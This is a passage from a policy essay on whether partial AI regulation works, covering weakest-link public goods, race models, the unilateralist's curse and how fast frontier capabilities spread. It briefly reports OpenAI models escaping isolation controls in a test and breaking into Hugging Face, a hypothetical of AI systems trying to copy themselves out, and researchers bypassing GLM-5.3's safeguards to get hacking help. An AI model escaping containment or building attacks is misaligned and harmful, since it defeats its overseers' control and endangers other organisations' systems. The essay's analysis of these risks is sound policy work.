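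Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means making harm less likely when something goes wrong and less severe when it happens. Many bodies would share the work, from software companies to firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA. They also want several regulators, ideally competing with one another.

This argument shares a premise with the weakest-link objection, that restrictions with gaps will eventually fail. MIRI concludes that the restrictions must cover everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should prepare for them to fail. Which conclusion is better depends on whether recovery from such a failure is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals, including open models and multiple regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready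 to change course.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) questioned whether AI is normal at all and concluded that its unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that nonproliferation could provide a few months' delay at most. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives some support for the short timescale, quoting a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that defenders have only "a short window" before today's best hacking abilities may be available without safeguards.

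Resilience also needs many agencies, legislatures and companies to work together, and by their own account the US government is bad at this. If they are right, decentralized management could fail for ordinary bureaucratic reasons, even without a reckless developer.

They have since kept the main argument but stated its limits more clearly. In July, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI starting to improve itself rapidly. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan said in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they take that possibility seriously, but still expect very capable models to remain widely available and want resilience to become central.

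In 2026, according to OpenAI, its models got past controls meant to isolate them during an internal test with reduced safeguards and broke into Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the original essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people would trust a system with consequential tasks only after it had proved itself in less important ones, which would expose dangerous behaviour early. The models reached another company's systems before the adoption process could filter them out. The damage was limited, so the event is evidence against relying on that filter alone, not against resilience in general.

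### What several imperfect layers can do

The weakest-link objection shows that partial coverage leaves some risk, but not that it leaves as much risk as no coverage. If ten developers could cause a catastrophe and rules make nine of them safer, the tenth is still dangerous, but the overall risk is usually lower. The exception is when the rules put the tenth developer in the lead, as MIRI fears a partial slowdown would.

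The objection also doesn't show that a universal regime is available. A government choosing a policy today can't choose a treaty that the United States rejects. It can work towards a universal treaty, but it still needs a policy for the years before one exists, and in case one never does.

Partial measures can also work together. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, and remedy the damage. Each gets a chance to stop what the previous one missed. If the risk without safeguards is *p*, and the three layers fail with probabilities *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, the remaining risk is:

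*p* × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10% and each of three layers independently fails half the time. The remaining risk is 10% × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1.25%. Any one layer would only halve the risk, but together they remove seven-eighths of it.

This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so that the second is as likely to stop a case that got past the first as it is to stop any other. That is often false. Suppose a fifth of the potential catastrophes involve something that defeats every layer, such as a superintelligence. The layers can't reduce the 2 percentage points of risk from these cases. They reduce the other 8 points to 1, so the total is 3%. Adding more layers of the same kind could reduce that 1 point further, but the total would never fall below 2%.

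Layers can fail together for more ordinary reasons. Several regulators might rely on the same faulty safety test. A race between the United States and China might lead both governments to relax their rules just as their companies become less careful. Unlike an accident, an attacker can also look for a route that avoids every safeguard.

Even a low risk adds up if it continues. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year becomes about 40% over 50 years, while a 0.5% chance becomes about 22%. Halving the risk is worthwhile, but someone who thinks the danger will last for generations can reasonably say it isn't enough. The case for layers is stronger if they buy time for something more durable, such as better alignment methods or wider agreement.

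### The questions that divide the two sides

1. Does safety depend entirely on the least careful developer, or does the care that others take also count?
2. How many companies and states can reach the frontier, and how soon will many more be able to?
3. Can the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips restrain developers in countries that have signed nothing?
4. Can threats of punishment or sabotage stop a holdout that is determined to go ahead?
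5. Can defences contain the harm after someone has built or released a dangerous system?
6. How well did the nuclear nonproliferation regime limit the danger from states that stayed outside it?
7. Have regimes for other hazards found ways to deal with lax jurisdictions?
8. Would a regime that covered every country have weak links of its own?

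## When safety depends on the least careful actor

If one developer is careless, whether the others' caution still makes the world safer depends on how their efforts combine. Economists study this question in the theory of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. A group of scientists who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. That doesn't settle the question, because some public goods depend on everyone's total effort, some on the best single effort and some on the worst.

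### Five rules for combining efforts

In this table, *x*ᵢ is the effort of party *i*, *X* is the resulting level of safety, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that party *i* causes a catastrophe. The symbol ∏ means the terms after it are multiplied together.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ | Countries cutting their greenhouse gas emissions |
| Minimum (weakest link) | *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | A ring of dykes around an island |
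| Maximum (best shot) | *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for everyone |
| Threshold | Safe only if the total, or the smallest contribution, reaches a level *Q* | Vaccinating enough people to stop an outbreak |
| Any failure suffices | *P* = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) | Several laboratories, each of which might release a virus by accident |

The weakest-link metaphor conflates two situations. Under the minimum rule, safety depends only on the least careful party, so extra care by anyone else is wasted. But if any single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, everyone's care matters, because each party is a separate source of danger.

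Other rules fall between the sum rule, which weights all contributions equally, and the minimum rule, which counts only the smallest. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to an earlier paper, described a family of these rules in which the smallest contribution has the most weight and larger ones have less.

### Why a weak link can encourage care

Hirshleifer (1983) introduced the weakest-link metaphor to economics in *From weakest-link to best-shot* and reached a fairly optimistic conclusion. He imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds the stretch of dyke on their own land. If the sea gets over the lowest stretch, it floods the whole island.

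Economists usually expect people to provide too little of a public good. If the islanders of Anarchia were paying into a fund for a single sea wall, each could give a little less and rely on the neighbours. But a resident who builds a low stretch of dyke floods their own house too. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is considerably milder under the minimum rule than under the sum rule, and worse under the maximum rule, where everyone can wait for somebody else to act.

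In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks reproduces a two-person version from a textbook. Contributing costs each person 1, and each receives 2 only if both contribute. Each therefore nets 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while someone who contributes alone loses 1. If one person contributes, the other does better by contributing too, getting 1 instead of 0.

The disadvantage of matching is that nobody has a reason to do more than the least enthusiastic person. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that under the minimum rule, reliability depends on the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost of effort. If the parties are identical, they choose the best level of effort for the group, regardless of their number. If their costs differ, adding parties tends to make the system less reliable, because a newcomer may have a higher cost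 of effort than anyone else. Under the sum rule, adding parties with different costs tends to make the system more reliable.

This matters for AI because developers and governments don't value safety equally. A company with a comfortable lead can spend months testing, while one that is running out of money may not survive the delay.

Brooks also argues that Anarchia isn't a very good example of a weakest link. A nervous resident could build a dyke around their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. On a square island with two owners, this takes a dyke as long as three sides of the island instead of two, but the neighbour's carelessness no longer matters. A country can do something similar against cyberattacks by securing its own networks. An inner dyke against a superintelligence is much harder to imagine.

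The law can help too. Varian found that under the minimum rule, making parties pay for any damage they cause is generally not enough to produce the right level of care. A negligence rule, which makes a party liable only if it took less care than a set standard, can produce that level. It also gives everyone the same level to aim for, which California's SB 53 does not.

### What happened in the laboratory

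Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) tested the sum, minimum and maximum rules on pairs of people playing for points. In one version, the second player saw the first player's contribution before choosing their own. The results strongly confirmed the theory for all three rules, with the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. In a harder version, both players submitted sealed bids at the same time and made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

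Later work supported the gloomy prediction for the maximum rule. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, had students play 14 rounds, each with a random partner. In 61% of games in the last five rounds, the first player contributed nothing and the second paid for everything, as the theory predicts for selfish players. When the students played one after the other under the sum rule, this happened only 17% of the time.

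The optimistic result for the minimum rule doesn't extend well to larger groups. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, say that it also holds up fairly well with three players, but that in larger groups contributions typically fall quickly to the lowest level. In the standard game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns

0.6 + 0.2*m* − 0.1*k*

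where *k* is the player's own number and *m* is the lowest number anyone picks. If everyone picks 7, they all earn 1.3. If everyone picks 1, they earn 0.7. Someone who picks 7 when another player picks 1 earns just 0.1.

Suppose you think each of the other players has a 90% chance of picking 7 and will otherwise pick 1. With one other player, picking 7 earns you 1.18 on average, more than the guaranteed 0.7 from picking 1. With nine others, the chance that all of them pick 7 is only 39%, and picking 7 earns you about 0.56 on average. You would then be better off picking 1, even though you think each player will probably pick 7.

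Cartwright and colleagues let one member of a group of four choose publicly before the others. Some groups did well when the leader picked a high number, but most still had poor results.

The weakest-link problem gets worse when actors don't know how much care is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, put students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Every member of a group lost €15 unless each of the ten contributed at least a threshold number of tokens. Groups that had first exchanged non-binding pledges usually succeeded when they knew the threshold was 15, but almost always failed when they knew only that it was between 10 and 20. Under the sum rule, the same kind of uncertainty made no significant difference.

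AI developers are more like the groups that failed, because nobody knows how much testing or restraint would be enough. But they have some advantages over the students. Only a few companies are at the frontier, they deal with one another repeatedly, and much more than €15 is at stake.

Actors could also make their promises conditional. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), players use smart contracts, which are agreements that execute automatically, to commit in advance to a rule for responding to one another. In a weakest-link game, the obvious rule is to match the lowest contribution anyone else makes. A player who does this can't end up as the only contributor. An AI company could similarly promise to slow down as much as its least cautious rival, but it would need a reliable way to monitor that rival.

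### When carelessness wins the race

Nobody on Anarchia profits from having the lowest dyke, but an AI company that skips safety work may launch first and take its rivals' customers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of 272 experts, describes this as a collective action problem. A developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large.

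In the book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes weakest-link goods from mutual restraint. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduced this classification and applied it to AI. Weakest-link goods, such as disease eradication and the security of nuclear materials, depend on the country that does least. That country may lack money or skill, so richer countries can sometimes pay to bring it up to a minimum standard. Mutual restraint means that countries refrain from something they may want to do, such as building or testing nuclear weapons. Barrett's table lists no need for shared financing of mutual restraint. The usual tools are treaties, norms and customary law, and enforcement is difficult.

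Both problems exist in AI. If a developer can't protect its models from theft, other governments could help it improve its security. That help would do little to stop a developer that understands the danger and races anyway because it expects to win.

AI Impacts also classed the technical work of making a superintelligence safe as a best-effort good, like asteroid defence, because one laboratory could solve the problem for everyone. Hirshleifer's theory suggests that people will do too little of such work, but AI Impacts expected governments in charge of AI development to make a substantial attempt unless they were racing. Even a complete solution would protect the world only if other developers used it.

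In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn, an economist and political scientist at Vanderbilt University, models how competition affects the minimum rule. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, *x*. Past some level of looseness, which nobody knows in advance, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of catastrophe is *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ), where *x*ₘₐₓ is the choice of the least careful developer.

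If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and looser restrictions give a developer a better chance of winning it. Its expected payoff is

*U*ᵢ = [1 − *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ)] × (*x*ᵢ^α / Σ*x*ⱼ^α) × πᵢ − *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ)

The prize is worth πᵢ to developer *i*, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1. α measures how much a technical advantage helps in the competition. Every developer has roughly the same chance of winning if α is close to zero, while the strongest developer is almost certain to win if α is very large.

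A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the risk, which the rival has already determined. So it loosens its restrictions until it matches the rival. In equilibrium (where no developer gains by changing only its own choice), all the developers have equally loose restrictions, even if some care far more about safety than others. The safest level they can share in equilibrium depends only on the developer that values winning most. There is also always an equilibrium where every developer is as reckless as possible.

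Competition can create a high risk of catastrophe even when winning is worth much less than survival. Suppose winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and risk rises in proportion to looseness. A developer with no rivals would take no risk, since it would win anyway. With two developers, Polborn's formula puts the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium at 6.7% when α = 3 and 42% when α = 30.

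Polborn found that risk is highest with two competitors and falls as more join. With many rivals, a small loosening is less likely to win a developer the prize, but causing a catastrophe is just as bad for it. For ten developers and α = 3, the formula gives a risk of 2.6%. That is too low, because the formula only rules out gains from small changes, and at that level one developer could gain by doubling its looseness. Allowing for larger changes raises the risk to about 3.4%, which is still half the risk with two developers.

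This is a reason to doubt that more developers always means more danger. But the model assumes that the same level of looseness is dangerous for everyone, so an eleventh developer that is no looser than the first ten adds no new chance of an accident. If each developer can fail in its own way, the eleventh adds a new chance of an accident even if it is no looser than the others.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence and reaches a bleaker result. A catastrophe would be equally bad for the leading and trailing developers, so its severity doesn't affect which position a developer prefers. But if a developer believes its safety work is better than its rival's, the worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the sooner it wants to launch. Dearnaley's imaginary company reasoned this way when it continued because it trusted itself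 more than its rivals.

### Working through the numbers

The next table compares two extreme assumptions about ten developers. If their dangers are independent, each developer has its own chance of causing a catastrophe, and one failure is enough. If they share a single danger, as in Polborn's model, anything that would cause a careful developer to fail would also cause the least careful one to fail. In that case, the total risk equals the highest individual risk.

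| Risk from each of ten developers | Total if the dangers are independent | Total if they share one danger |
|---|---|---|
| All at 10% | 65.1% | 10% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 10% | 17.8% | 10% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 10% | 10.8% | 10% |
| All at 1% | 9.6% | 1% |
| All at 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Ten developers who each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe pose a total risk of 9.6%, slightly less than the 10.8% posed by nine excellent developers at 0.1% each and one reckless developer at 10%. The weakest-link objection is right that most of the danger in the second group comes from the reckless developer. Making the other nine perfect would reduce the total only to 10%, while making the reckless one as careful as the others would reduce it to 1%.

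The nine developers' care still eliminated most of the risk. If they had all been as reckless as the tenth, the total would have been 65%, assuming the dangers are independent. When individual risks are small, the total is close to their sum, so removing a percentage point of risk from any developer lowers the total by about the same amount, though the careful developers have less risk left to remove.

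The objection is much stronger if all ten developers share one danger, because the risk is then 10% whether nine of them are excellent or none are. The truth is probably between the two columns. Frontier developers use similar methods and may have the same blind spots, but they differ in their security, their staff and how they use their models. Both columns leave out the possibility that rules for nine developers would put the tenth in the lead.

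Even independent dangers don't have to add up this way if people learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls a version of the formula naive for AI systems within one company. The company might catch one system trying to copy itself out and then increase scrutiny of all similar systems, or shut them down. Suppose ten systems would each try once, at different times, each with a 10% chance of success. The formula gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the company catches the first failed attempt and then shuts down all the systems, the chance is only 10%.

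The same could happen between companies, but only if the warning is public and the others act on it. A developer outside the rules might see another company's near miss as an opportunity to overtake it.

### When everyone means well

Competition and recklessness aren't necessary for one developer to cause a disaster. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, studied groups in which every member wants what is best for everyone and any one of them can go ahead alone. They all estimate whether an action would do more good than harm, and the most optimistic estimate decides. If the probability that each of *N* members wrongly judges a harmful action to be good is *p*, and their errors are independent, then the probability that at least one goes ahead is

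*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose five well-meaning developers are each deciding whether to launch a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. All five are equally careful, so a regulator could not identify the weak link in advance.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

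*Strategic Preemption* also uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for its result about developers that distrust their rivals, but the curse that Bostrom and colleagues describe affects people who aren't competing.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests three remedies for groups in which any member can act alone. Members can share their evidence, though this may not end the disagreement. They can act only if they estimate that the action's net benefit is well above zero, since being the only one who wants to go ahead is a sign of having made a mistake. Or they can leave the decision to an institution or a vote.

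If a launch needed the votes of three of the five developers, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 41% to 0.9%. If four developers accepted this rule and the fifth ignored it, the chance would be about 10%. That would still remove about three-quarters of the risk, but nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the fifth developer. Voting would not help if all five relied on the same faulty safety test.

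The unilateralist's curse can also block good decisions. Some treaties take effect only if every signatory ratifies them, so one mistaken government can stop them. If 20 governments each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, it would fail about 88% of the time.

### When there are many potential attackers

Misuse is different because millions of people might eventually have access to a dangerous model. An attacker can also choose where to strike. In experiments on networks that fail if any one part fails, *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* found that attackers often concentrated on a single random target, more than 80% of the time under one rule for deciding who won each target and almost 45% of the time under another. Someone looking for an AI model to misuse can try several and use the one with the weakest safeguards, rather than choosing at random.

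When many people could each cause a catastrophe, even a large reduction in their number may hardly reduce the total risk. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1% chance of causing one, the total risk would be over 99.9%. With 500 people, it would still be 99.3%.

Bostrom has a different reason for estimating that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this type of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Bostrom treats each factor of ten in that number as roughly equally likely, so a requirement of 10 to 100 attackers is about as likely as one of 100 to 1,000.

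To see why the reduction is so small, suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers, and the number needed to cause devastation could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, a range of four factors of ten. Cutting the attackers to 5,000 prevents devastation only if more than 5,000 are needed. On Bostrom's assumption, the chance of this is about 7.5%.

He is more hopeful about dangers that involve only a few powerful states. Making even a few of them more peaceful could greatly improve the odds. That would be difficult, but easier than changing the minds of nearly everyone who wants to destroy civilization.

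### Which rule fits which pathway

The literal weakest-link rule fits misuse best. It fits loss of control well only if developers share the same dangers, or if competition makes them all as reckless as the worst one. The table lists loss of control through many slightly unsafe systems separately, because that kind of disaster could happen without any single developer causing it.

| Pathway | Rule that fits best | Why |
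|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Minimum | Attackers can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, so better safeguards on other models do not stop them |
| Loss of control at a frontier developer | Any failure suffices | Each developer could lose control of its own system, so each one's care reduces the total risk. The minimum rule fits better if they all share one danger |
| Loss of control through many slightly unsafe systems | Threshold, applied to the total | Each system does a little damage, and the catastrophe comes when the total passes some level. Careful developers can partly make up for careless ones |
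| Conflict between states | Any failure suffices, with a need for mutual restraint | One government can start a war and may expect to gain by striking first. Few states are involved, so changing the behaviour of one can matter a great deal |

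## How many actors can reach the frontier, and for how long

One answer to the weakest-link objection is that an agreement only has to cover developers who can build a catastrophically dangerous system, and the price of frontier AI may keep their number small. If only a handful of companies in two countries can afford to build the most capable models, rules for those companies would cover every such developer, even if most governments had signed nothing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make a careful version of this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders on computing power, so overseeing those companies would address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

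### The price of entry

The most expensive training runs have cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. These figures come from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. They are probably too low for the newest models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would rise more than 40-fold in three years. Companies rarely disclose what a model took to train, and the largest run that Epoch AI knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organizations.

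A newcomer would have to pay for much more than one training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to uses such as experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

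Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*) and takes about two years to build.

### Who is near the frontier

Three American companies lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with 166 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in the November issue). The newsletter Interconnects AI counts "4 substantive providers" of closed models, whose weights are private.

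The group just behind them is larger. In Epoch AI's data from May, at least seven developers had a model within ten points of the leader. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta from the US, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) from China.

The Chinese companies have much less to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

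For now, the reply is right about the frontier. An agreement that bound perhaps ten companies in two countries would cover nearly everyone who could build the world's most capable model next year. But even an agreement that small might be hard to reach, because it would need both the US and Chinese governments, which have so far got no further than undefined "minimum guardrails".

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

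Pilz and colleagues explain how a capability can become common without the leaders losing their lead. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on training. The money buys a number of operations that depends on the price of hardware, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the developer's algorithms turn those operations into performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

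This has two consequences. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders move on to things nobody could do before. In the paper's illustration, a large company is the first to reach Capability X. A mid-sized company can afford it later, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company is far ahead and may have found a dangerous Capability Y.

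The leaders' advantage grows if they also increase their spending and keep their best algorithms secret, as they have done. It shrinks if performance has a ceiling. For example, computers have recognized handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves accuracy much. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already guide a novice through making a pathogen, a more capable one may not add much to the danger, and the leaders' caution stops mattering once others have caught up.

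Some dangerous models may need little compute even when first developed. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, around a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. They worry that similar tools could help people design biological weapons. An agreement among the biggest spenders would not cover those tools.

### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

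If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years, and a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 3.7 × 10^24. The cost would fall further because chips are improving too. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that growth continues, the cost would fall about 89-fold in three years, and a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $3.4 million.

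Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and three more years at that rate would multiply it by 125. If algorithms also became 27 times as efficient, the leaders would have the equivalent of 3,375 times the compute they have today, and a company with a fixed budget would have the equivalent of 89 times what it has today. The gap between them would widen nearly 40-fold, but the smaller company could do things that only a far richer one can do today.

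The usual estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell threefold a year up to 2023, counting only improvements in pretraining. For 2023 to 2025, estimates that include later stages of training range from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. These are much less reliable because they depend on a few models and on the choice of benchmark. Even at 20-fold a year, the compute needed would fall 8,000-fold in three years, but nobody knows whether such a rate could last that long.

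Individual models show how large the drop can be. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher in January 2026 than Grok 4 had about six months earlier, with roughly 1/86 of the training compute. This is an extreme case. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI probably used its compute inefficiently. In a less extreme case, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about an eighth of the compute.

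These gains are a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and far below California's 10^26. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22. But Epoch AI notes that if regulators leave a threshold unchanged, it will cover a large number of models as training runs grow. If they raise it to keep the number manageable, the unregulated models will increasingly include ones that were at the frontier a year or two earlier.

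Using a model is getting cheaper as well. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a range of five- to tenfold. These figures matter for misuse, where the attacker only needs to run a dangerous model, but they don't include the cost of training, so they can't be used to estimate how many developers could build one.

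### How far behind open-weight models are

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long a capability stays with the companies that first built it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well to the day the open model's weights were released. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind.

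Other researchers mostly find longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Epoch in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looks at the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

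| What the researchers measured | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, December 2026 | 93 days (177 for the best American model) | Raschka |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
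| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. A developer can tune a model to do well on questions it has seen, making it look closer to the frontier than it is. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

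It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, but the average lag reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, but its lead over the best Chinese open-weight model is probably well under a year.

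### Distillation and theft

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A follower with only an ordinary customer's access can send millions of questions to a leading model and train on the answers, which saves it from repeating much of the leader's research.

Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. If copying saves a lot of experimentation, followers should be able to put a larger share of their computing budget into final training runs. Denain and Wu checked this against the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese company, published before going public. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% when its video models are left out, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

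Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year. By these estimates, its final training runs cost about $27 million in total, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI's cost in 2024.

Although distillation saves followers money, it makes them partly dependent on the leaders. A company that trains a model on Claude's answers can approach Claude's level cheaply, but it gets much less help in going beyond that level. This supports the argument from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues that an American slowdown would slow China too.

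Theft is worse for an agreement among leading companies. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might break into a leading company and steal a model's parameters. The thief gets the model itself, possibly before its release, without having to train one. If the victim is part of the agreement, its security is the weak link, even if it follows the other rules.

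### Reaching the frontier first and reaching a fixed level later

The claim that few actors can build the most dangerous systems could mean two things. It may mean that few can be *first* to reach a new capability, which is true today, and rising costs could keep it true for years. It may also mean that few will *ever* have a capability that is dangerous now, which is usually false because many more actors gain the capability later, often within months.

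Advanced AI hacking ability has already spread from one company to anyone with the hardware. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and released it only to selected partners. That summer, AISI warned that its lag estimates could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. By September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this model was also strong at building complete attacks.

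In tests, researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but others have also found the model highly capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

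Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but it couldn't keep the capability rare. AISI points out that nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. The number of people who could use such a model may keep rising even if nobody trains anything new. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

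An agreement among a few leaders addresses loss of control much better than misuse. If the first uncontrollable system comes from a frontier developer, rules for frontier developers apply to the right companies at the right time. For misuse, those rules mostly determine how much warning everyone else gets.

If the leaders agree to stop, the level they stop at becomes a fixed target. Suppose superintelligence takes an amount of compute that only three companies can afford. If those companies carry on carefully, nobody else is likely to get there before them. If they halt, the access effect continues. The cost keeps falling, and eventually a fourth company can afford what the first three decided not to build. A halt among the leaders therefore has to cover more and more actors the longer it lasts, unless it also stops the research that makes training cheaper. This is why Scher and colleagues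 want to restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

### How much time a halt would buy

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 figure of six months for a pause by the United States alone is now towards the long end for general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind on the index that Raschka uses, and open-weight models were four months behind on average on Epoch's index. Six months is still reasonable for hacking, and may be too short if private benchmarks are more accurate. Any better models that American companies haven't released would add to the lead.

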